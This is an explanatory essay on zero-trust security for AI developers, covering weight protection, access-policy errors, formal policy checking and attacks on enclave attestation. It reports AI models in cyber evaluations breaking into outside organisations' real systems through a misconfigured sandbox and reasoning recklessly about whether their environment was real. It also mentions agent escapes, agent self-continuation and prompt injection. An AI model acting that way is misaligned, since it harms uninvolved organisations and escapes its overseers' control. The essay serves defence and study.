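# What zero-trust security for AI systems leaves uncovered

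## What zero trust checks, and what it has to trust

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which no request gains access because of where it comes from. A laptop inside company headquarters faces the same checks as a laptop in a hotel. Access depends on who is asking, what condition the device is in and what a written policy allows. Security engineers also build the system as though an attacker were already inside it, a design rule they call "assume breach."

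Zero trust is particularly relevant to AI developers. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Zero trust protects the weights better than the older method of guarding the edge of a network. But every check depends on something it does not examine, such as a signing key, a chip or a rule written by an administrator. Much of the remaining risk in a well-built system lies in these dependencies.

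### From the perimeter to the single request

Older corporate networks used a firewall to separate the inside from the internet, and staff who had logged in could reach a broad range of machines. These networks were vulnerable to lateral movement, in which an attacker who got past the firewall, with a stolen password or an infected laptop, could move from machine to machine with little to stop them.

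In 2009 the Operation Aurora hacking campaign hit Google and other companies. Google responded by rebuilding access to its internal systems under the name BeyondCorp. Its engineers first recorded network traffic to learn what normal use looked like, and found unexpected and unauthorised traffic. They gave each managed device a certificate and listed it in an inventory. They also put internal applications behind a gateway that granted access based on the user, the device and the device's condition. Working from a Google office no longer gave anyone extra access, and unmanaged devices could not reach the applications.

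The idea is older than BeyondCorp. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, argued against trusting a request because of its network location, and John Kindervag, then an analyst at Forrester, later named the idea zero trust. The standard reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, August 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Zero Trust Architecture* describes zero trust as a collection of ideas for minimizing uncertainty when a system decides, request by request, who may do what on a network that its owner must regard as compromised. Rose and colleagues chose the word "minimize" deliberately, and add that uncertainties cannot be eliminated.

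### The parts of the architecture

Three components control access. The policy engine decides whether to allow a request. The policy administrator opens or closes the connection accordingly and issues any token the session needs. The policy enforcement point sits in front of the resource, and all traffic to the resource goes through it. In a typical deployment, a small program on an employee's laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine. If the engine approves, the administrator configures a channel between the laptop and the enforcement point, and encrypted data begins to flow. The administrator can close the channel later, for example when the session times out or a security alert arrives.

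The policy engine uses five kinds of input: the request, a database of people and software accounts, a database of devices and their observed state, the requirements attached to the resource, and outside intelligence about current threats. Rose and colleagues call the procedure for combining them a trust algorithm. It may apply fixed criteria or add up a score, and some versions also use the requester's past behaviour.

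Seven tenets govern the whole:

- Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
- The organisation secures all communication, wherever it takes place on the network.
- It grants access for one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs.
- Its policy is dynamic and takes account of identity, device and circumstances.
- It measures the integrity of its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
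- It authenticates and authorises strictly before access, and keeps re-evaluating afterwards.
- It collects as much information as it can about its systems and uses it to improve the policy.

The tenet about sessions in Rose and colleagues allows that the evaluation of a requester may have happened only "sometime recently", and not directly before the transaction. This hardly matters for a person who opens a database twice a day, but it matters more for an AI agent (an AI system that acts through tools, accounts or code) because an agent can take many actions within one approved session.

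A gate also cannot apply policy to anything that happens beyond it, whatever its settings. NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" calls the area behind the gate an implicit trust zone and compares it to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed security and is trusted equally. Zero trust keeps this zone small by moving the gates as close to the resources as possible, but the zone is never empty.

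In 2020 no vendor sold the complete set of components, and the authors judged the market too immature for widespread adoption. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes example systems that NIST has since worked on with 24 collaborators. Missing components are therefore less of an obstacle, but the question of what the components themselves depend on remains.

### One request for a weights file

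Suppose an AI developer keeps a model's weights in a one-terabyte encrypted file, and an engineer asks to load the model on a server and run it. Copying the file over a 10-gigabit-per-second network link takes a little over 13 minutes. The decryption key, at the common length of 256 bits, is only 32 bytes. To steal the weights, a thief needs either both the file and the key, or the decrypted weights from the memory of a running machine.

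The request goes through five steps: the system identifies the requester, evaluates the policy, attests the machine, releases the key, and then runs and logs the session. Identity, policy and logging are part of the architecture NIST describes. Attestation and key release, as used in this example, come from hardware security. A careful developer would add them because the weights are so valuable.

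The engineer identifies themselves with a password, a second factor and a certificate stored on the laptop. To rely on these, the developer has to trust the system that manages accounts, the authority that issued the certificate, and whoever enrolled the engineer. The system establishes only that someone has the right credentials, so the developer also has to trust that the person at the keyboard is the engineer.

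**Evaluate the policy.** The policy engine compares the request with the rules and finds, for example, that this engineer may load this model on approved servers until the end of the month. This step also requires trusting the people who wrote the rules, every administrator who can change them, and the databases that record the engineer's role and whether the laptop has its patches. If a rule grants too much access, the engine can issue a valid approval for a request that should have been refused.

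The developer does not want to send a decryption key to a server that runs altered software or whose operator can read its memory. So the server uses an enclave, a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data from the machine's own operator. An enclave is also called a trusted execution environment, or a confidential virtual machine when it holds an entire virtual machine. (Rose and colleagues use "enclave" to mean a group of resources behind one gateway.) In remote attestation, the hardware computes and signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and a distant party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. This requires trust in the chip's design and firmware, in the manufacturer's protection of its signing keys, and in whoever drew up the list of acceptable fingerprints. Even a genuine attestation shows only which software the machine loaded,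 and that software may have a flaw.

**Key release.** The developer stores its master key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The file's key is stored, encrypted, beside the file. Once the earlier checks have succeeded, the HSM uses the master key to decrypt the file's key, then sends it to the enclave, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. The developer has to trust the HSM's maker and firmware, the staff who administer it, and the rule that ties key release to the earlier checks. An HSM protects a key against extraction but offers much less protection against misuse by a caller who is authorized to use the key.

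**Running and logging the session.** The software in the enclave decrypts the terabyte of weights and starts to answer queries, while a log of the session goes to the monitoring system. The developer has to trust that the software does not write the decrypted weights anywhere else, that the log is complete and out of an intruder's reach, and that a person or program reads it in time.

A root of trust is a component or key that other checks rely on but that no deeper check verifies. The example has at least three, with different owners: the key behind the developer's certificates, the chip manufacturer's signing key, and the master key in the HSM. The trusted computing base is wider. It includes all the hardware, software and people whose failure can break the guarantee, including HSM administrators and anyone who writes a firmware update. Security engineers try to keep it small. An enclave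 shrinks it by removing the server's operating system and operator, but adds the chip manufacturer's isolation and attestation machinery.

The number of checks is a poor guide to the strength of the whole system, because each of the five steps takes the results of earlier ones as given. A thief with the engineer's credentials and laptop has to defeat only the identity check. The policy engine then approves an entitled account, the server provides a genuine attestation, the HSM releases the key as instructed, and the log shows an engineer at work. A forged attestation undermines the later steps in the same way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has a one per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a theft would be one in ten billion if all five had to fail, and about 4.9 per cent if one failure were enough. The real figure depends on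 which step fails.

### Residual risk

In security engineering, residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place. Rose and colleagues tie zero trust to NIST's Risk Management Framework, under which an organisation identifies and evaluates the risks of its work and then either mitigates or accepts them. They note that an organisation could cut a resource off from the network entirely and allow access only from a connected terminal, but that in most cases this would be disproportionately restrictive and could keep people from doing their work. An agency has to accept some risk to perform its mission.

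In its simplest form, residual risk is a sum over the attack paths that the controls leave open:

R = Σ (pᵢ × Lᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that an attack along path i succeeds within some period, such as a year, and Lᵢ is the loss if it does. Suppose a developer estimates the loss from stolen weights at $1 billion. A path with a yearly probability of one in a thousand adds $1 million a year to R. If the true probability is one in ten, the same path adds $100 million.

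The developer rarely knows which of these it faces. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire because many houses burn, but there is no comparable record of thefts of frontier model weights. Even if there were, past frequencies would be a poor guide because attackers pick the path with the best prospects. Simple addition also assumes that the paths do not overlap, but one stolen administrator account may open several. The sum also leaves out any path that nobody has thought of. The formula is still useful for comparison. It shows that a control that closes one path leaves the other terms unchanged, and may raise some of them if attackers shift their effort. But nobody has enough evidence to use it to measure how safe a developer is.

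### The threats that NIST lists

The 2020 document's chapter on threats to zero trust itself opens by acknowledging that no enterprise can eliminate cybersecurity risk. It claims only that a well-implemented and well-maintained design can reduce overall risk and protect against common threats.

The first risk is subversion of the decision process. The policy engine and policy administrator approve every connection. Someone who can edit their rules can make unapproved changes or mistakes, and a compromised policy administrator can grant access to resources that should be off limits. Rose and colleagues recommend careful configuration, monitoring, and an audit log of every change. This is sound advice, but it still relies on whoever reads the audit log.

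The same concentration exposes the system to denial of service. If an attacker floods or cuts off the policy administrator, or a cloud provider accidentally takes it offline, the business may stop. Copies of the administrator in several locations reduce this risk but don't remove it. Such an outage makes the weights file unavailable but does not reveal its contents.

The paper acknowledges that zero trust offers limited protection against stolen credentials and insiders. It should confine a compromised account to what that account may normally reach, which is a real gain over perimeter security, but attackers will then target the accounts that already have access to what they want. In the paper's example, someone with a human resources employee's credentials and company device may still be able to read the employee database. A trust algorithm that considers behaviour may detect an unusual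 pattern of access, but it is unlikely to detect a thief who keeps to the usual pattern. The stolen-laptop case described above is the same, with an engineer in place of the HR employee and a weights file in place of the database.

Detection is even harder when an organisation's tools cannot inspect traffic because it is encrypted or comes from devices the organisation does not own. This may be true of some, possibly most, of the traffic on a network. Defenders can still study its metadata, such as source and destination, and use machine learning to classify the traffic as probably valid or possibly malicious.

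The list also covers software agents that help to run the security system. How such agents should prove their identity was an open issue in 2020. One worry was that an agent might authenticate with a simple key where a human administrator would need several factors. Another was that an attacker might trick an agent into doing something the attacker had no right to do. The second worry predates the common use of language-model agents, and it now reads as an early description of prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads.

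Two other entries deserve more attention than they get. Attackers have reason to steal stored logs and policy files, because the policy files show which accounts can reach valuable resources. An organisation that depends on one vendor's proprietary formats may also be unable to leave when that vendor has a security failure. NIST's survey, discussed in an appendix, found that more research was needed on what a successful compromise looks like in an organisation that uses zero trust.

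### What the 2020 document leaves out about AI

Special Publication 800-207 discusses AI as a defensive tool for classifying traffic or administering the network. It does not separately address model weights, training data or inference (running a trained model on new inputs). Arguably it doesn't need to, because a weights file is a data source and an inference server is a computing service, so both count as resources under the first tenet. NIST took a similar view of AI in general in May 2026. Its slides for the *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) state that the controls for AI systems will largely resemble those for any other software.

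The reply is right about access but weaker on what follows it. If someone has already copied the weights, revoking their account does not remove the copy. Someone with permission to add training data can change how a model behaves without opening the weights file. Inference often serves outside customers, and Rose and colleagues say that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on customers or the general public. Their tenets do not cover anonymous public services.

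US agencies spent much of 2026 on one part of this gap, AI agents. On 1 May the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), with counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It has 30 pages and more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, and its first risk category is agents that have more access than their task requires. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes a passage that calls for continuous authentication at runtime and "centralized policy decision points for each action", which is much stricter than the per-session rule of 2020. The agencies also advise that organisations should ideally use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks,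 and work on frontier model weights does not fit that description.

CISA and the NSA joined NIST in October 2026 to issue *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. (US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order of 29 September, as ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains.) Under these practices, developers should restrict the means by which an agent could keep itself running. National Law Review's summary, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, highlights copying model weights and running unmonitored inference as special concerns. Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, which applies the "assume breach" principle to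 the developer's own model.

The scope is narrow, however. If an attacker directs the agent through prompt injection, the agencies count its actions as instructed and do not treat the event as a control incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* objects that the document's monitoring layers are the model, the software around it, the host and the network, with no mention of identities and access tokens. Its author co-founded a security vendor and has an interest in the matter, but the omission does make these practices harder to combine with zero trust, which puts identity first.

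NIST had not finished connecting zero trust with AI security. Its Cyber AI Profile is meant to apply the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI, but NIST (2026) acknowledged in a discussion essay that public comments showed the profile needed further revision to deal with agents. At the May session, NIST was still asking participants how to include zero trust in the profile. It was also drafting control overlays, which adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. It had begun with predictive systems and planned separate volumes on generative AI, secure development and agents, with work continuing into early 2027. NIST also plans guidance on incidents that involve models, training data and agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the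 security chief of the vendor Trellix said the government's efforts on agents were "barely starting". That seems unfair given the guidance of May and October, but it is much more accurate for the overlays and the profile.

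## Errors in access policies

A policy engine that enforces a wrong rule can allow a breach even when every component works as designed. Stronger authentication would not help, because the breach does not involve impersonation.

### Two reasonable rules

Suppose the AI developer keeps its papers, datasets and model weights in one storage system, where every object has a tag. An administrator writes two rules for AI agents. Agents may read any object tagged "research", because they help staff with literature reviews. They may also edit tags, because staff want to hand over the tedious job of keeping thousands of files in order. The weights file is tagged "restricted".

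An agent asks to read the weights file, and the policy engine refuses. The agent then asks to change the file's tag to "research", which the second rule allows. When it asks to read the file again, the first rule allows it because of the new tag. The engine has applied the rules correctly all three times, but the agent now has an encrypted copy of the file. If the rule for key release relies on the same tag, the agent can get the key too.

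For any object o, the two rules are:

may_read(o) ⇔ tag(o) = "research"

may_retag(o) ⇔ true

An agent can read only objects that have the right tag, but with at most one tag edit it can read any object in the store. A reviewer who checks the rules one at a time will miss this, because neither rule is at fault alone. The reviewer has to check what a requester could reach through a series of permitted steps. The agent needn't be malicious. An agent asked to tidy the archive may well decide that a file about model training belongs under "research".

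*A Survey of Data Security* (Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) explains that under mandatory access control, the people and programs subject to a policy cannot change it or alter anyone's access rights. Military classification is the standard example. Discretionary access control lets them pass on their rights or change an object's attributes. The tag rule looks mandatory, since an administrator wrote it, but it works as a discretionary rule because agents control the tag.

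The safest repair is to keep access tags in a separate field that only the data's owner can edit. A narrower repair would let agents edit tags but refuse any edit that adds "research". This requires a tool that can inspect the new value, which some tools cannot do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Its role-based rules can allow or forbid changing the number of running copies of a program, but they cannot forbid only a reduction to zero. Forbidding only that reduction requires a second mechanism, admission control, which examines the content of each change.

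### How the errors arise

The simplest error is granting broader access than needed. This error probably persists because nobody reports having too much access, while people with too little cannot do their work and report it the same day.

AI agents add to the problem when they act under broad accounts of their own. If an engineer may load one model and the deployment agent may load all of them, the engineer can load any model by asking the agent. Security researchers call this a confused deputy. Podala Narasimha proposes a token that names both the person and the agent, so that a tool permits only actions that both are allowed to take. He would also withhold a few permissions that lead to many others, such as reading stored secrets, issuing access tokens and editing roles.

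Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a similar clean-up in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A company-wide effort that began in April reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It does not say how many accounts lost access, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

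Allow and deny rules can also combine in ways their writers did not expect. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), refuses a request unless some rule permits it, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any permission. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error during evaluation. Suppose one rule permits researchers to read everything in a folder, and another forbids them to read any object whose classification is "secret". If someone adds a secret file and forgets to classify it, the "forbid" rule may produce an error. In that case, Cedar ignores the rule and lets researchers read the file. Refusing every request after an error would prevent this, but one faulty rule could then stop all work. Cedar has a validator that uses declared data types to catch mistakes before deployment, but the typing is optional.

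Access policies are harder to review when several kinds apply to one request. In AWS, one policy may be attached to a person's role and another to the data, and within a single account a grant in either is often enough to allow access. A reviewer who reads only the role's policy can therefore wrongly conclude that the person has no access. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier formal work concentrated on individual policies, and present an analyser that covers several types together.

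Two parts of Podala Narasimha's own design can conflict. One is a sample guardrail that prevents agent accounts from deleting workloads. The other is a suggestion that an agent can impersonate the person it works for, so that Kubernetes applies that person's permissions. Kubernetes substitutes the impersonated person's name before it runs such guardrails, so the request would no longer match the condition that identifies agents, and the guardrail would not apply. Podala Narasimha calls the samples illustrative, and a condition that also recognised impersonated requests would fix this one, but a team that copied both parts could easily miss the problem.

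A correct rule can still give the wrong answer if its inputs are out of date. An engineer who changed teams yesterday may still have the old team's access because the staff database updates overnight. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, calls the delay between deciding on a policy and enforcing it "governance latency":

GL = t_e − t_d

Here t_d is the time of the decision and t_e is the time enforcement begins. If agents act at a rate λ, they take λ × GL actions under the old policy. Sharma imagines 5,000 medical AI agents that each make 100 recommendations an hour. If a new rule takes 14 days to reach them, they make 168 million recommendations in the meantime.

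Sharma labels all of these actions unsafe, which overstates the danger because only those the new rule would have refused are a problem. If it would have refused one in 10,000, only 16,800 recommendations were unsafe. The 14 days for manual review are also assumed rather than measured. The formula is more useful for showing how little delay a fast system can tolerate. With a delay of one minute, the same agents would still make about 8,300 recommendations under the old rule.

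The attributes an access policy relies on can be false as well as out of date. A Kubernetes label, a file's tag or a laptop's report about its own patches is only as reliable as the people and software that can write it. Policy authors should therefore check who can change each attribute, and whether that includes the people or agents the policy is meant to restrict.

Copies of the same policy can also stop matching. A developer may set the same limit, such as "agents may not delete anything", in a cloud console, a Kubernetes rule and a gateway in front of the agents' tools. Later someone changes one copy and forgets the others. If a request has to pass every check, the strictest copy applies, and the mismatch mostly causes outages. If the checks are on different routes to the same data, an agent can do whatever the loosest copy allows. Podala Narasimha recommends enforcing important limits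 inside Kubernetes itself, because an agent with a stolen token might bypass the gateway.

An administrator of the policy engine can cause any of these errors on purpose, either by changing the rules or by adding an account to a privileged group, which has the same effect but leaves the rules untouched. In Sharma's design, policy authors work outside the system that enforces the rules and sign each new version with a key held in separate hardware. An intruder on the enforcing machine then cannot substitute a different policy without breaking the signature. An earlier version resolved conflicting updates by timestamp, which exposed it to updates with false dates. The current version instead tracks which update followed which.

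Signing does not stop an author with a valid key from signing a bad rule. Requiring a second person's approval makes this harder, if that person reads the rule carefully. Podala Narasimha's threat model assumes that the policy engines, the gateway and the identity provider are trustworthy. Most designs have to make some assumption like this, so their guarantees do not cover a hostile administrator.

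### Searching for a forbidden request

Testing a policy with sample requests finds only the errors the tester thought to look for. Testing every possible request is impractical. If a request has ten attributes with 100 possible values each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

Automated policy checking treats the policy as a logical formula instead. The developer also writes a specification, which states the limits that the policy must respect. A program called an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") then looks for a request r that satisfies

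Allowed(r) AND NOT Specified(r)

The formula describes a request that the policy allows and the specification does not. If the solver finds such a request, it can return it as an example of the error. If it proves that none exists, the policy stays within the specification for every request the formula can represent.

Take the tag example again. The policy allows someone to read an object if they belong to the weights team or if the object has the tag "research". According to the specification, only the weights team may read the weights file. The solver looks for a reader of the weights file who satisfies

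(team = "weights" OR tag = "research") AND NOT (team = "weights")

It immediately finds one: an agent from any other team, when the file's tag is "research". This result matters even though the file's tag is "restricted", because it shows that the tag is the only thing protecting the file. The administrator should then ask who can edit the tag.

The check only detects whether a policy allows more than the specification does, so a policy that refuses everyone would pass under any specification. To make sure that staff can still work, the developer has to run a second search, for requests that the policy should allow but doesn't.

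AWS uses this method in Zelkova, a tool that translates AWS access policies into formulas, compares their behaviour and verifies their properties (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*). The underlying problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, but in practice the answers come quickly enough for routine use. The abstract of an Amazon talk, *Zelkova*, reports more than a billion solver queries a day and gives examples of users' questions, such as whether an unauthenticated person can reach a particular resource. That volume shows that the method is practical, but not how many of the policies were wrong.

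Zelkova analyses a policy language that already existed, whereas Cedar's designers kept their language simple enough to analyse from the start. According to *Cedar* (2024), the language's logical encoding is sound (if the solver finds no violation, there is none) and complete (any violation it reports is real). *How We Built Cedar* adds that the encoding is decidable, so the solver can always reach an answer in principle. The solver can, for example, confirm that a rewritten set of policies grants exactly the same permissions as the old one. This comparison is also the best available defence against drift, but it works only between policies that somebody can translate into the same logic.

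Cedar's designers modeled Cedar in Lean, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, and proved important properties of the design. They wrote the working version in the programming language Rust, so the proofs apply to it only as far as it matches the Lean model. *Cedar* also reports that the language makes everyday decisions far faster than two other open-source policy languages, OpenFGA and Rego, though the comparison comes from Cedar's own developers. Speed matters because a zero-trust system makes a decision for every request.

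### What a proof leaves open

The specification is the weakest part of the method, because people write it and can make the same mistakes in it as in the policy. If the administrator in the tag example had specified that "agents may read only objects with the tag research", the solver would have found no violation, because the policy enforces that rule. Agents could still get around the restriction by adding the tag themselves. A better specification names the weights file, or states that no agent may edit an attribute that controls its own access.

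*Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that Zelkova classifies a policy as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. Counting addresses is sensible, but the count doesn't show who can use them. A policy could stay below the threshold and still admit a small block of addresses that a cloud provider rents to anyone with a credit card.

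The same difficulty affects policies that a language model drafts. A solver can check them as rigorously as it checks policies written by people. But if the same model turns an administrator's plain-English request into both the policy and the specification, it may misread the request the same way twice. The solver would then prove that the policy meets the specification, even though the policy is wrong. Someone who understands the purpose of the rule should write or at least review the specification.

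A proof also assumes that the attributes are correct. It can show that only members of the weights team can read the file, but not that the staff database lists the right people as members.

Finally, the proof covers only what the model includes. Zelkova's check of a single request does not cover a sequence in which an agent first edits a tag and then reads a file. A model checker can examine sequences because it explores, step by step, the states a system can reach. Sharma ran a model checker called TLC on a simplified version of the EHV design. It generated 1,738 states, 324 of them distinct, to a depth of eight, and found no forbidden action. This is useful evidence about the logic of the design, but a real deployment has far more states. Sharma accepts that a constraint missing from the formal policy will not be enforced. A backup copy of the weights on a forgotten server, or a network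 route that nobody recorded, would also be outside the model.

### A sealed network that was open

In July 2026 Anthropic found that it had made this last kind of mistake. It had been testing how well its models could hack by having them look for a piece of information hidden on another machine. An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. These had live internet access, but Anthropic believed they did not and told the models so in its prompts. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, models in six test runs gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

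The network allowed the models' connections, so the models did not have to break out of anything and there was no failed check to investigate. The prompts did not limit where the models could look, either. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

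In its July account, Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. Checking the settings against an agreed specification would have caught a misconfiguration. But if the companies had different specifications in mind, each could have checked its own work and found nothing wrong. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it made the access available unintentionally, which suggests a misconfiguration. But it also promises a clearer process for agreeing on each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers, so there was probably some of both.

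Irregular made another error that no access rule would have revealed. It gave the target in one exercise a fictional company name that matched a real internet domain, and its background check missed the match. Irregular now plans to repeat such checks continuously because people keep registering new domains, which can make a safe configuration unsafe without anyone editing it.

OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration had also given its models internet access in tests that Irregular ran for it. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's July review had covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts in which internet access was also open, so the company did not at first have a complete list of the runs that the error affected. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no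 further incidents of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and had acted recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Most of this evidence comes from companies with a stake in how the incidents look, though METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has agreed to investigate. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that Irregular gave few details of its repairs.

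The remedies are mostly simple. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to block internet access by default, verify that it is blocked before every evaluation and monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment that may be false.

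Direct verification matters because a configuration error can stay hidden for a long time. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 runs would have no incidents about 90% of the time. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment would probably have exposed the problem in seconds.

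These figures cover only errors that led to harm, which are much rarer than errors overall. When Anthropic reviewed its internal evaluations, it found that models had used various misconfigurations, though without compromising any outside system. In a separate review in the spring, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its main training mix. That figure includes broken tasks and environments that rewarded cheating, so the share with access errors must be lower. Automated monitors had caught some of the flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

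## Forged attestation and broken enclaves

A developer who runs a model on someone else's server cannot directly test whether the server's operator can read the memory. Remote attestation provides a statement signed by the hardware instead. Since October 2025, researchers have published several ways to get a valid signature on a false statement. Some need less than $1,000 of equipment, and others need only software.

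### From launch to key release

Most of the recent research concerns SEV-SNP, the enclave technology in AMD's EPYC server processors. SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A small separate core on the same chip, the secure processor, runs AMD-signed firmware that sets up the memory protection and produces the attestation reports.

When the server launches the developer's virtual machine, the secure processor computes a hash of the machine's initial memory, called the measurement. The virtual machine then requests a report from the secure processor, and the hypervisor passes the encrypted request and reply between them. The report contains the measurement, the machine's configuration and the firmware version numbers. The secure processor signs the report with a key unique to that chip.

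The virtual machine's owner then has to decide whether to believe the signature. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that the owner fetches certificates from AMD's key server and checks that they link the signing key to AMD's root key. If they do, and the measurement matches the expected one, the owner sends the virtual machine its secrets. In the weights example, this is when the HSM releases the file's key.

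A developer that releases the key at this point makes several assumptions:

- The signing key has never left the chip.
- The firmware is as new as the report claims.
- The measurement describes the virtual machine that is really running.
- Nobody has interfered with the virtual machine since its launch. The secure processor takes the measurement only once, so a report cannot reveal later changes.

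Researchers have broken all four.

### AMD's versioned key

The signing key in SEV-SNP changes with the firmware version. AMD introduced this after a failure in SEV-SNP's predecessors, where each chip signed its reports with one permanent key. An attacker who controlled a server could reinstall old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to extract the key, and then sign reports that claimed any firmware version. Firmware updates did not help, because the key stayed the same.

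The new design starts from a secret root seed in the chip and hashes it repeatedly. Version numbers run from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the seed S(v) for firmware version v follows from two rules:

S(255) = root seed

S(v − 1) = H(S(v))

H is a one-way hash function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Version 10 of the firmware gets the root seed hashed 245 times, and version 9 gets it hashed 246 times, so version 10 can compute version 9's seed by hashing its own once more. AMD allows this so that an updated server can still attest as an older version. But an attacker who has taken over version 9 would have to reverse H to sign as version 10.

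The full design repeats the procedure for three layers of updatable code: the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode, which controls how the main processor carries out its instructions. Each layer has its own version number. When one layer produces the seed for the next, it adds padding before hashing so that the seed is not also a link in the old layer's chain.

With this design, a security update can restore trust in a server. AMD fixes the flaw and raises the version number, and the developer stops accepting reports with a lower number. A hostile operator can still reinstall the old firmware, but the old firmware cannot sign as the new version. This protection depends on keeping the root seed secret, because anyone who has it can compute the seed for every version.

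Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from an EPYC 7413, a first-generation SEV-SNP processor from AMD's Milan family. They first needed a way to run their own code on the secure processor under any firmware version, even an old one. AMD had acknowledged a suitable flaw in a 2021 bulletin without giving technical details, and Shen and Qin worked out how to exploit it. They then found that the chip protects its most sensitive fuses (one-time switches that store permanent data) against reading but not properly against writing. They developed two independent ways to recover the root seed using this weakness, and named this part of the attack BadFuse.

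Other researchers had already extracted such seeds by disturbing the chip's power supply, which usually requires opening the server. BadFuse needs only software. The attacker must fully control the host and be able to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, and a cloud operator can do both.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need to act, because BadFuse depends on an earlier attack that exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This reply is weak because the versioned key is meant to keep flaws in old firmware from affecting the reports of new firmware. AMD's answer to the 2021 flaw relied on that protection, since owners of SEV-SNP servers could check the firmware version through attestation. An attacker who has the root seed can make that check pass on any version.

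Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. Each chip has its own seed, so an attacker must extract the seed from every chip they want to impersonate. But a cloud operator owns the chips and can choose which one to attack. Cloud providers can load their own signing key for SEV-SNP reports, but the versioned key secures the channel used to deliver it, so using it doesn't avoid the problem.

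Shen and Qin propose several repairs. AMD could write-protect the fuses that hold the seed and use a hash of the firmware's contents when deriving keys, so that altered firmware would get the wrong keys regardless of its reported version number. Including the hash would end the ability to attest as an older version and prevent AMD from issuing two releases under one version number. The fuse protection would have to be built into the hardware, so it would come too late for Milan processors already in use.

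### Attacks on the memory bus

Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP is TDX, and its older technology for protecting single programs is SGX. Both encrypt a server's memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Anyone who can watch the traffic between processor and memory can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

Earlier work put the cost of equipment for watching this traffic at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They used it on an Intel server that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date, and extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestation reports. TDX and SGX both rely on this key, so the researchers could sign reports for either technology, about any software, without running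 an enclave.

They then tested the key on deployed systems. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, relies on TDX to keep its operators honest. With a forged report, an operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Secret, a private-contract network with a market value of $57 million, shares one master key among all its nodes. Chuang and colleagues got this master key by reading a private key from one node's enclave. They did not need to forge a report, so replacing Intel's attestation keys would not have stopped them.

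On AMD's newest chips, the same equipment revealed signing keys inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, after other researchers used the ciphertext to recover secrets, including neural network weights. The feature does not hide the ciphertext from someone with a probe on the memory bus.

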